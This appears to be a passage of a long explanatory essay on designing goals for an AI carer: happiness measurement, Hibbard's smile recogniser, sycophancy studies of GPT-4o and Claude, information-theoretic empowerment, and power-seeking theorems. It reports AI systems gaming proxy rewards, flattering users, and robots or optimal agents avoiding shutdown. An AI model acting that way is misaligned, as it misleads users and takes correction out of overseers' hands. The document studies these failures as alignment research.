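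Response times can therefore help to rank two groups. If, at every point in time, more people in one group than in the other have already answered "happy" and fewer have answered "unhappy", then that group is happier at every level, and no stretching of the scale can reverse the result. The care homes would fail this test because Birch House has more residents far above any reasonable cut-off and more far below it, so it would produce more quick answers of both kinds. In Liu and Netzer's survey, the method could rank groups by their average satisfaction with work and social life in every comparison. For overall happiness with life, it worked in only some comparisons. It never worked when people could choose a middle answer, since someone who gives that answer slowly may be near either boundary. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the theory in *Time is Knowledge* and use it to test whether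 extra income adds less happiness the more one has.

The most systematic reply comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, who measured how unevenly people would have to use a scale before published findings reversed. They look at the gaps between neighbouring answers, scaled so that the gaps add up to 1, and define

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

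C is the standard deviation of the gaps between adjacent points on the scale, divided by the largest standard deviation possible. It is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. If the four gaps on a five-point scale are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.087 and the largest possible is 0.433, so C is 0.2, or 20 per cent non-linear. In the experiments, many people used the scale linearly or almost linearly, and extreme departures were rare.

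Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran the analyses in 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals, covering more than 28,000 estimates. About 60 per cent of the results can change sign if the response scale may be stretched in any way that preserves the order of the answers. With only plausible stretches, the share drops to about 25 per cent. Precise estimates held up far better than doubtful ones. So Bond and Lang were right about the logic, but their examples make survey research look more fragile than it usually is.

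This is less reassuring for the designers of an assistant than for economists, who can often stop at the direction of an effect. The direction often stayed the same, but the effect's size relative to other effects did not. The findings that unemployment lowers reported satisfaction and income raises it are fairly robust, but the amount of income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially, even under plausible departures from linearity. The assistant has a limited budget to spend on one woman, so it needs the relative sizes of the effects to decide whether a month of home visits is worth more than a warmer bedroom.

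### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

In Hibbard's plan, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, without questionnaires. Engineers would build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as fixed emotional values, so that people's happiness reinforced whatever the machine had just done and their unhappiness discouraged it. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors use learning programs to predict share prices, and would use those predictions to choose their actions. Hibbard called the intended result "unconditional love for all humans". His slide *Design Machine Values* adds that the machines should have no values based on self-interest, and should behave like a mother with her children rather than reduce everyone to a single average.

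Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. To see how this could happen, suppose every training photograph shows one person, and the recogniser learns to count smiles. It will be right about every photograph, since one smile means one happy person. But a more powerful machine searching for the highest score can do better than cheering up one person, who can only provide one smile. A sheet of ten thousand microscopic smiles scores ten thousand times as much, and training never penalised this because nobody thought to include an example of it.

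Hibbard answered in 2006 that a recogniser good enough for a super-intelligence would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. He complained that Yudkowsky was assuming an implementation too poor to make distinctions that people make easily.

Yudkowsky thought this reply misunderstood the error. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), he argued that calling an outcome stupid only means that it ranks low by one's own preferences. A machine whose preferences come from the recogniser would rank the tiny faces first. It might correctly infer that its designers had hoped for something else, but have no reason to act on this.

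Hibbard's answer does deal with the literal example, since a recogniser that reads people better than humans do should be able to tell a woman from a picture of one. But the machine searches for the highest score among all the states it can bring about, so the recogniser must also be right about faces that people wouldn't think of showing it. A single strange state that it overrates is enough to make the method fail. Even a recogniser that made no errors about expressions would reward a machine for drugging the woman until she beamed, because the expression would be real. Asking her wouldn't help either, since she would presumably say she felt marvellous.

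### Knowing and caring

In 2022, people arguing online about this old dispute disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had expected the machine not to know what happiness is, or not to care. One participant insisted that the issue had always been whether it would care. In this participant's view, a super-intelligent AI would of course understand human values, just as it would understand engineering, but it would not pursue those values just because it understood them.

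His opponent said that this missed Hibbard's proposal, which was to train a recogniser of happiness early and install it as the AI's goal. The AI would then pursue whatever the recogniser had learned to count as happiness. It might come to understand happiness later, as it built up its picture of the world, but that understanding wouldn't affect its goals. The prediction of tiny faces is therefore a prediction that the recogniser will have learned the wrong concept, which is a failure of knowledge.

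Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) supports this reading. It describes the real problem as "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of a category like "good" when no set of training examples can define them completely. The same essay dismisses the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on won and lost games. A third participant remarked that this had aged badly, because later game-playing programs learn in a similar way. The first participant objected that those programs also search through possible moves. But one of AlphaGo's networks won 85 per cent of its games against the strongest open-source Go program without any search.

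The first participant accepted that the 2008 passages were better evidence for his opponent's reading, then divided the difficulty into three parts. Weak systems, he said, will struggle to learn a concept like happiness, which even people can't define. A system strong enough to learn it may be too strong for anyone to correct its goals. And even if the concept were perfectly clear, nobody knows how to make a system pursue it. His opponent disputed the last point, saying it is straightforward to have an AI optimise for a concept once a trained model has a really clear version of it. But he didn't think Hibbard's original plan would work, and he preferred empowerment as a goal.

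Learning what happiness is looks like a more tractable problem for AI than it did in 2008, because language models' judgments match people's in many ordinary cases. But the dispute was always about what happens when a system pursues the highest score, where it is hard to separate knowing what happiness is from aiming at it. One part of a system can represent happiness well while the part that supplies the reward represents it badly, so the system acts on the worse representation.

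The exchange also produced an objection that applies even without a super-intelligence. A recogniser learns from examples labelled by people, who make mistakes. It predicts their labels best by learning what looks happy to them, even when they are wrong. A machine that maximised this measure would get very good at making things look happy. Developers of chat assistants have already run into a modest version of this problem, because they train their systems partly on what users approve of.

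### Assistants tuned to please

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them even when this made its advice worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

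According to OpenAI, the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can happen. Say the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 40 per cent of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.66. At 45 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.665, and a system that maximises the total switches to flattery.

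The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. The small comparison was a poor safeguard because it measured whether users liked the answers, the same signal that had caused the trouble. This is OpenAI's own retrospective diagnosis, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

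Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

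People were randomly assigned the answers they got, so the difference can't be due to the type of person who seeks out flattery. But the experiments recorded only what people intended straight afterwards, not whether they made up with their friends in the following weeks.

The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues provides weaker evidence about causes but covers real use on a large scale. Its main sample came from a single week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 filtered out purely technical conversations, then graded the others from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk, and the researchers checked its grading against human labels. Anthropic reports that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion. The figure was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and about 1 in 6,000 for actions, such as sending a message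 that Claude had written. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5 per cent, and close to zero in those about software.

Users usually asked for what Claude gave them, such as advice on what to do or a message to a former partner, and accepted it with little resistance. Claude rarely pushed them toward a particular choice. An assistant could therefore pass a test for manipulation and still take over someone's decisions by doing what she asks each time.

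Approval reflected some kinds of harm but not others, which limits its use as a proxy. It dropped where users had apparently acted on Claude's moral verdicts or sent its messages, but stayed high where they had come to believe something false, even though some of these users lost money or damaged relationships. Most of them kept their false beliefs. The most likely explanation is that people can only mark down a harm they have noticed. Someone who sends a stilted message soon gets an angry reply, whereas someone who believes in an imaginary conspiracy may blame the conspirators for whatever goes wrong. If so, collecting more ratings or collecting them later would help detect bad messages but not false beliefs.

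Developers also cannot rely on a learned reward model to correct for this. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Better models also make fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about mistakes may take up less of the sample. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that training on approval was making assistants worse, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it acknowledges elsewhere that AI companies'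 published analyses often address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. It has since let three external institutions run their own studies on its data.

These studies measured approval, not happiness in any of the senses that philosophers distinguish. A thumbs-up is a judgement about an answer, made within minutes by someone who chose to give feedback. A hedonist could accept every finding and still say that the developers had maximised the wrong thing, because momentary satisfaction with a reply is different from the pleasantness of a life. To test that objection, researchers would have to randomly assign people to more or less sycophantic assistants, follow them for a year with experience sampling, and see which group felt better. The group that received more flattery might feel worse because it had led them to quarrel with their friends. If they felt better, the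 hedonist would have to decide whether to recommend the flattery.

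## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

An assistant that tries to widen the woman's options needs to know what she could do and what would happen if she did it, but it doesn't need her to score her evenings. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure an agent's options with a number defined the same way for any agent, whatever its body or goals. In their illustration, an agent that can perform a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result has no control over its world. Another agent can reliably bring about either of two situations that it can tell apart, so it has two futures to choose from.

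### Bits and channels

Information theory measures control of this kind in bits. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or 3 bits, and picking out one of N takes log₂ N. *Entropy* extends this to unequal probabilities:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads is usually right.

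*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later observation S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once we know A. Suppose the woman has a switch for her hall light and presses "on" and "off" equally often. If the switch always works, her choice removes all the uncertainty about the light, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it misfires one time in ten and does the opposite, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The switch still obeys her 90 per cent of the time, but she has lost nearly half of her control, measured this way.

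Mutual information also depends on her habits. If she always pressed "on", it would be zero even with a perfect switch, though she could still turn the light off whenever she liked. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce, so it doesn't depend on her habits. Suppose her remote control has a third button that sets the light at random. Pressing all three equally often gives 0.67 bits, because a third of her presses leave the light to chance. Pressing only "on" and "off", equally often, gives 1 bit. No other habit gives more, so the capacity is 1 bit.

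*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the standard way to find this maximum, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving every action the same probability. It then measures how much each action's results differ from the average across all actions, shifts probability towards the actions that differ most, and repeats. With the three buttons, each round doubles the probability of each reliable button relative to the random one. The estimate rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, and approaches 1.

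### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's body and surroundings as a channel. The input is a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the output is what the agent's sensors register at the end of it, S. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(Aⁿ; S), where the maximum is over all probability distributions p(aⁿ)

The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to score a situation, and the agent doesn't have to act on it. In practice, an agent that maximises its own empowerment usually scores each situation it could move to next, then moves to the one with the highest score. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff. It doesn't jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. If its footing is unreliable, it also keeps back from the edge. A dead agent has zero empowerment, because all its actions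 have the same effect.

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one result, the formula for empowerment simplifies to log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, an agent that senses its position on a grid and can step in four directions or stay put has 25 possible two-step sequences. Many of these end in the same cell (left then right has the same result as staying put twice).

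| Starting place | Cells it can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of an open floor | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| End of a corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |

The lowest and highest of these values match the minimum and maximum that Klyubin and colleagues found for two steps in a maze of 100 cells. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of reachable states doubles, so three more reachable cells add a full bit at the end of the corridor but only 0.3 bits on the open floor.

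Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the open grid. With five steps, an agent far from the box can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box gets in the way, so empowerment near it falls slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of the agent's and the box's positions counts as a separate outcome. The researchers didn't have to tell the agent that movable boxes are useful and fixed ones are a hindrance. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box.

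### Mirrors and echoes

The last result follows from ending the channel at the agent's own sensors, which can also reward trivial influence. Suppose the woman sits in front of a mirror and can make 32 gestures that she can tell apart by sight. Her reflection gives her 5 bits of empowerment, more than she gets from two steps on an open floor. If she calls out any of 1,000 words in an echoing stairwell, she hears her choice come back, which gives her almost 10 bits. An assistant that maximised this version of empowerment could therefore score highly by installing mirrors. If she sent a letter that changed her grandson's life but never learned of its effect, that effect would not count.

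Salge and colleagues argue for requiring perception because an agent has to sense its influence in order to use it again. Even echoes can be useful, since an animal in the dark can use the echoes of its own sounds to detect objects around it. But the formula counts an echo just as much when the listener learns nothing from it.

Designers can instead end the channel at the state of the world. The mirror then adds nothing, because it doesn't change what the woman can do to her surroundings, and the letter counts whether or not she learns of its effects. But the state of the world includes the position of every speck of dust, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a mathematical "sensor" to select the parts of the future state that count. Someone also has to decide how finely to measure those parts. If the woman can walk to any point in a 16-metre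 hall, she has 4 bits of empowerment measured to the nearest metre and 10.6 measured to the nearest centimetre. At the finer scale, the hall may count for more than a front door that she can lock or unlock, which is worth 1 bit at either scale. The designers can correct for this only by judging what matters to her, though empowerment was meant to reduce the need for such judgments.

### What the number leaves out

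Even when the states are chosen sensibly, empowerment ignores whether they are worth reaching. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three time steps. Under one policy, a robot blocks all four goals and gives the person a board of seven switches that serve none of them. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. Under the other policy, the robot freezes the board and lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the useless board.

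Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole sequences of events, whereas the original formula counts only final outcomes. But the original formula also gives the board a higher score, 6 bits to 2.32, because the switches can end up in 64 different arrangements and the person with goals in only five situations.

The example is contrived, so it is worth knowing how empowerment does when nobody has set a trap for it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no option was worthless. They then ranked the situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's average chance of reaching her goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (Heitzig and Potham's alternative measure of power is built directly from such chances.)

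Empowerment can also count options that the woman doesn't know how to use. If she has forgotten the PIN for her bank card, the basic formula gives her the same score as if she remembered it, because some sequence of four digits would still unlock her account. Salge and colleagues describe versions that allow for ignorance by averaging over the circumstances an agent can't tell apart. If she has no idea what the PIN is, every sequence has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so her choice doesn't affect the odds. The PIN is then worth 0 bits to her, compared with 1 bit if she remembers it. An assistant using this version would have a reason to help her recover the PIN, but it would first need a model of what she knows.

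This doesn't help when the difficulty is working out what to do. The maximum in the formula covers every sequence of actions, however hard the right one would be for a person to find. Nothing about a scrambled Rubik's cube is hidden from her, and it has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so with enough turns it gives her about 65 bits of empowerment even if she could never solve it. An assistant could therefore raise her score by giving her a control panel that she can't understand.

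### How far ahead to look

The number of steps, n, affects which places score well. In the maze, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits and depends only on the walls around a cell. Ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, which corresponds to just over 20 reachable cells at the low end and about 85 at the high end. It tends to be highest in cells that are a short walk from the rest of the maze. If n were large enough, an agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would score 6.64 bits and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Only permanent losses, such as a wall that nobody could remove, would then lower the score.

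Randomness, by contrast, can make empowerment shrink as the time horizon lengthens. Suppose the woman's light switch works perfectly, but each hour there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else flips it. Her choice carries 0.53 bits of information about the light an hour later, 0.32 bits after two hours and less than 0.01 after ten. An assistant that looked only at the state of the light ten hours ahead would see almost no value in mending the switch if it broke.

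### Estimating it in large problems

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the horizon grows. With five actions, a ten-step horizon has almost ten million sequences, and each further step multiplies that by five. One shortcut is to try a random sample of sequences and count the distinct states they reach. According to Salge and Polani, this works only when the world is deterministic and made up of separate states, and when the outcomes don't spread out too much. Counting is misleading if outcomes are random. A woman who rolls a die can get six different results, but she can't choose which one, so the die gives her 0 bits of empowerment.

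*Variational bounds* can deal with randomness. A neural network looks at the outcome and guesses which actions led to it. The better it can guess, the more the actions must have affected the outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

ln [q(actions | outcome) / p(actions)]

where q is the probability that the network gives to the actions actually taken, and p is their probability before anyone sees the outcome. (Using log₂ instead of ln gives the answer in bits.) For the switch that misfires one time in ten, a network that is 90 per cent confident in the obvious guess gives the correct value of 0.53 bits. One that is 99 per cent confident gives 0.32, and one that is 70 per cent confident gives 0.36. For any fixed way of choosing actions, the average can't exceed the true mutual information, which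 is why it is called a lower bound.

A low estimate may therefore mean that the woman has few options, or only that the network is inaccurate. An assistant that maximised the estimate might steer her towards situations where the network is accurate. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, report that such methods are often biased and unstable in training, and often need a lot of data. Their alternative learns a representation in which the outcome is a matrix times the actions, plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The capacity of such a channel is easy to calculate. They compared it with two variational methods on simulated systems much simpler than a household. All three learned to keep a ball in the middle of a box, where it can move freely in every direction, but only the new method consistently balanced a pendulum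 upright.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also argues that concrete versions of empowerment need extensive modelling assumptions, which don't scale well to complicated settings. It proposes assistance that maximises the influence of the human's actions on the environment. *Successor features* are one way to estimate this influence. They are a learned summary of the states likely to follow from the present one, giving less weight to later states. The more this summary changes depending on what the human does next, the more influence that choice has. The assistant can learn these summaries from records of past events, without simulating every possible sequence.

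### From the robot's empowerment to the person's

An AI that maximised its own empowerment could be a dangerous carer, since Hayashi and Takahashi point out that this often takes the form of power-seeking. Salge and Polani's robot also calculates the human's empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from her actions to her sensors, and chooses its own actions to raise it. The robot is part of her surroundings, so if it blocks a doorway, she can reach fewer places and her empowerment falls.

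It is harder to say what a person can bring about when a robot is also reacting to her. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. Salge and Polani use three separate quantities, which correspond loosely to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that a robot must protect humans, obey them and preserve itself.

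| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's | Human's | Protects her and keeps the robot out of her way |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's | Robot's | Keeps the robot within her influence |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Keeps the robot in working order |

Salge and Polani illustrate human empowerment with a simulation in which a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't harm the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets her pass. It is low when the robot stands right beside her, because it restricts her movement. When the robot is far away, small changes in its position don't affect her empowerment, so trying to increase it gives the robot no reason to come back.

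Transfer empowerment supplies that reason. It is high when the woman's actions affect what the robot senses, either because she can affect the robot directly or because it reacts to her consistently. If it reacts consistently, she can learn to direct it with gestures. SensorimotorAI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) illustrates a related distinction with three musicians playing together. The violinist's empowerment is how much her notes influence what the others play, and her *plasticity* is how much she listens and responds to them, which is the behavior transfer empowerment rewards in the robot.

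The mirror problem also arises here, though. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, the robot copies the human's movements whenever it can see her, and this alone earns it a high score. They acknowledge that the calculation measures only how consistently the robot responds, not how well its actions match hers. A robot that turned left whenever the woman asked for tea and right whenever she asked for help would score as well as one that brought the tea and fetched help. Similarly, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens stays the same if someone rewires the controls so that every request produces the wrong result.

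The robot's own empowerment is included to keep it working. A broken robot has zero empowerment, so designers don't need to add a penalty for breaking down. But maximizing its own empowerment also makes the robot tend to avoid people, who are unpredictable and may switch it off. In a computer game that Salge and Polani describe, a companion character avoided standing in the player's line of fire because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely. It was less likely to flee when the researchers had it assume that the player meant it no harm.

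In another of their simulations, a safety system shuts the robot down whenever the human comes within a set distance. The robot's own empowerment falls in the same area where transfer empowerment rises, because the more control the human has over the robot's position, the less the robot has. Suppose the robot has 3.70 bits of its own empowerment when it is out of the human's reach, where she has no influence over it. Within her reach, its own empowerment is 2.58 bits and transfer empowerment is 1 bit. Suppose also that her own empowerment is the same in both places, so it can be left out of the comparison. If the robot weights the three quantities equally, it stays out of reach, because 3.70 is more than 3.58. If transfer empowerment counts double, the total within reach rises to 4.58, and the robot comes within reach. The designers' choice of weights would therefore determine whether she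 could switch it off.

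## Why might empowering people serve goals that the AI does not know?

The assistant has to lead the elderly woman through one of two doors, neither of which opens from the inside. The red door opens onto a hall with three rooms, and she can settle in whichever she likes best. The blue door leads straight to a fourth room. The assistant knows nothing about her taste in rooms, so it treats each room's value to her as an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

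The blue door is then worth 0.5 on average. The red door is worth 0.75, because she gets the best of three draws, and the best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1). But each of the four rooms is equally likely to be her favourite, so the favourite is behind the blue door for one woman in four.

| What the assistant does | Average value to her |
|---|---|
| Always opens the blue door | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.625 |
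| Always opens the red door | 0.75 |
| Knows her tastes and opens the right door | 0.8 |

She loses fairly little when the assistant makes this mistake. If the fourth room is her favourite, it is worth 0.8 to her on average, and the best room behind the red door is still worth 0.6. An assistant that only counts rooms gains 0.125 over a coin toss, and learning everything about her tastes would add only 0.05. Jacob Cannell argues for empowerment by applying the same reasoning to everything a person might ever want.

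### Cannell's four premises

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell thinks at least one of four statements must be true: instrumental convergence is false in realistic environments, approximate empowerment is no use as a motive for an advanced AI, such an AI will not learn models of itself and others, or an altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell finds the first three implausible, and concludes that an altruistic AI may be easier to build than many people expected.

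The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Steve Omohundro proposed a version for AI in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave another in 2012. Cannell asks readers what they would like to become in a thousand years, and expects them to want more wealth and health whatever their answer. He adds that if convergence were false, that would be good news of another kind, presumably because AIs with strange goals would then have less reason to seek power. But it would also remove the reason to think that empowering people serves those people's goals.

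One premise is that a capable AI will need to estimate roughly which situations leave it able to act. It can't calculate this exactly, and the basic formula counts even action sequences that nobody could work out. Cannell expects any powerful AI to solve these problems for its own purposes. The resulting estimator could then serve people as well.

An AI that plans must predict its own future behaviour, and Cannell thinks it will use much the same machinery to predict other agents. Chess players do this when they ask what they would play in their opponent's position, though poker players need to know more about their particular opponent. The idea resembles empathetic simulation, but Cannell's assistant has to predict only what the woman could do, not what she would enjoy.

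A selfish AI needs only a small change to become altruistic. The selfish AI predicts possible futures, finds itself in each, estimates its own power there and picks the plan with the highest score. The altruistic AI does the same, but finds the woman and estimates her power instead. Cannell compares this to the golden rule, since the AI treats her as it would want to be treated if it were in her place and were either selfish or very patient.

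One reader of the essay asked why at least one of the four statements must be true, since all could be false. The objection is fair, because an AI could have an excellent estimate of its own power and an excellent model of the woman while its designers had no reliable way to connect the two. Steven Byrnes raised a related doubt in the comments. He had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. His own concept of empowerment comes from everyday examples and doesn't extend to strange cases, so he sees no reason to expect that an AI's would.

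Cannell replied that empowerment would be the AI's core objective from the start, not a concept it happened to pick up. He accepted that pointing an objective at the right thing in a learned model of the world is a fundamental problem, but said that a selfish AI faces it too. He answered most technical objections the same way, arguing that whatever would stop an AI from empowering people would probably also stop it from empowering itself.

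This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the AI may get no signal when it misjudges the woman's power and she fails as a result. If it misjudges its own power, it soon fails at something and can learn from the error. Even if the change from selfish to altruistic were as small as Cannell thinks, that would only make an empowering AI easy to build. Whether such an AI would help her depends on instrumental convergence, for which there are now some theorems.

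### What the theorems establish

Researchers disagreed for years about whether capable AI agents would tend to seek power. Some thought it followed from having almost any goal, and others thought that the worry came from imagining machines as people. To clarify the matter, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best policy looks like for most reward functions, rather than for one in particular. They define an agent's power in a state s as

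POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V* is the highest discounted total reward the agent could get from s under R, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For the two doors, the formula gives 0.75 for the hall and 0.5 for the fourth room.

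The proof swaps values between rooms. If the highest of four different values is behind the blue door, exchanging it with the value of any room behind the red door makes the red door the better choice. Each arrangement that favours the blue door therefore has three counterparts that favour the red one, so the red door is better in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. This count is the same for any four different values, so it requires no assumption about random numbers between 0 and 1. In these theorems, "most reward functions" means most of the rearrangements of any given reward function.

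The theorems hold under fairly strict conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in and follow an optimal policy. The options on one side must also contain an exact copy of those on the other, apart from the names of the states. The room behind the blue door can be matched with any room behind the red one, but messier choices may have no such match. The most widely applicable theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward (γ = 1). Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final outcomes, so they tend to avoid being switched off, which is usually a single outcome.

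This argument requires the agent to be patient. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next moment, so it would compare the fourth room with the hall itself, and the two are equally likely to be nicer.

The best policy sometimes leads towards less power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Every final outcome available from the less powerful state is also available from the more powerful one, but reaching it through the more powerful state takes longer. Similarly, a woman who wants bread from the shop next door shouldn't go to the railway station first, even though she could reach many places from there. Turner repeats the result in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

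POWER also differs from empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. In another, two situations have the same empowerment at every horizon, even though only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently. POWER correctly ranks that situation higher for most reward functions. Because the two measures can rank situations differently, a theorem about POWER doesn't automatically support an AI that maximises channel capacity.

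Turner has been careful not to overstate these results. The original paper ends with a warning that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. It also points out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than shuffling values at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) stresses that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents may be far from optimal. It also cautions against treating the reward function as the trained agent's goal, because reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

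Their own result drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally and requires only that its decision procedure is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the blue door has three distinct variants that lead to the red one, then at least three times as many settings lead to the red door as to the blue. An agent that maximises reward is retargetable, and so is one that picks a room at random, but an agent that takes the blue door whatever its settings is not.

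The random agent shows that such a tendency may mean little for anybody's welfare. It ends up behind the red door three times in four because there are more rooms there, but it gets 0.5 on average wherever it goes. To justify a helper, we need to know that the person benefits from having options, and a proof that agents tend to end up near options doesn't establish that.

### From an agent's own goals to a helper's

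The theorems concern agents that pursue their own goals, whereas the woman's assistant chooses a door and then she chooses a room. This difference matters less than one might expect, at least for a single decision. An assistant that doesn't know what she wants should consider each goal she might have, work out the best she could achieve from the hall, and average the results. POWER measures this average, apart from the rescaling. However, the calculation is correct only if the assistant is right about several things.

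The red door's advantage of 0.25 over the blue door depends on the woman choosing well once she gets to the hall. If she finds her favourite room with probability p and otherwise picks at random, the red door is worth 0.5 + 0.25p. When p is one half, the advantage falls to 0.125, and the effort of choosing could cancel the rest. Turner and colleagues recognise the problem. You could, in principle, pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which measures what an agent would achieve with the best policy it knows about. An assistant that used this version would need a model of what the woman knows how to do.

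The assistant also has to count the options as she would, and it can't learn how from the layout of the building. If the three rooms behind the red door differ only in their wallpaper and she doesn't care about wallpaper, they are one option to her, and both doors are worth 0.5.

A rule that suits most goals can still do badly on average, because it doesn't account for how much the other people have at stake. Suppose the fourth room is a hospital ward that one woman in ten urgently needs and values at 5, while everyone else values it as before. The red door is still the better choice for about two women in three, but the blue door is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.95 on average, compared with 0.75 for the red door.

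An assistant can get all of this roughly right without knowing her particular goals. It needs to know that old people tire, that wallpaper seldom matters and that hospitals sometimes matter enormously. A system trained on human writing probably knows most of this, and it is much less than a full account of her values. But it is still knowledge about what people want, and the argument was supposed to show that the AI could do without such knowledge.

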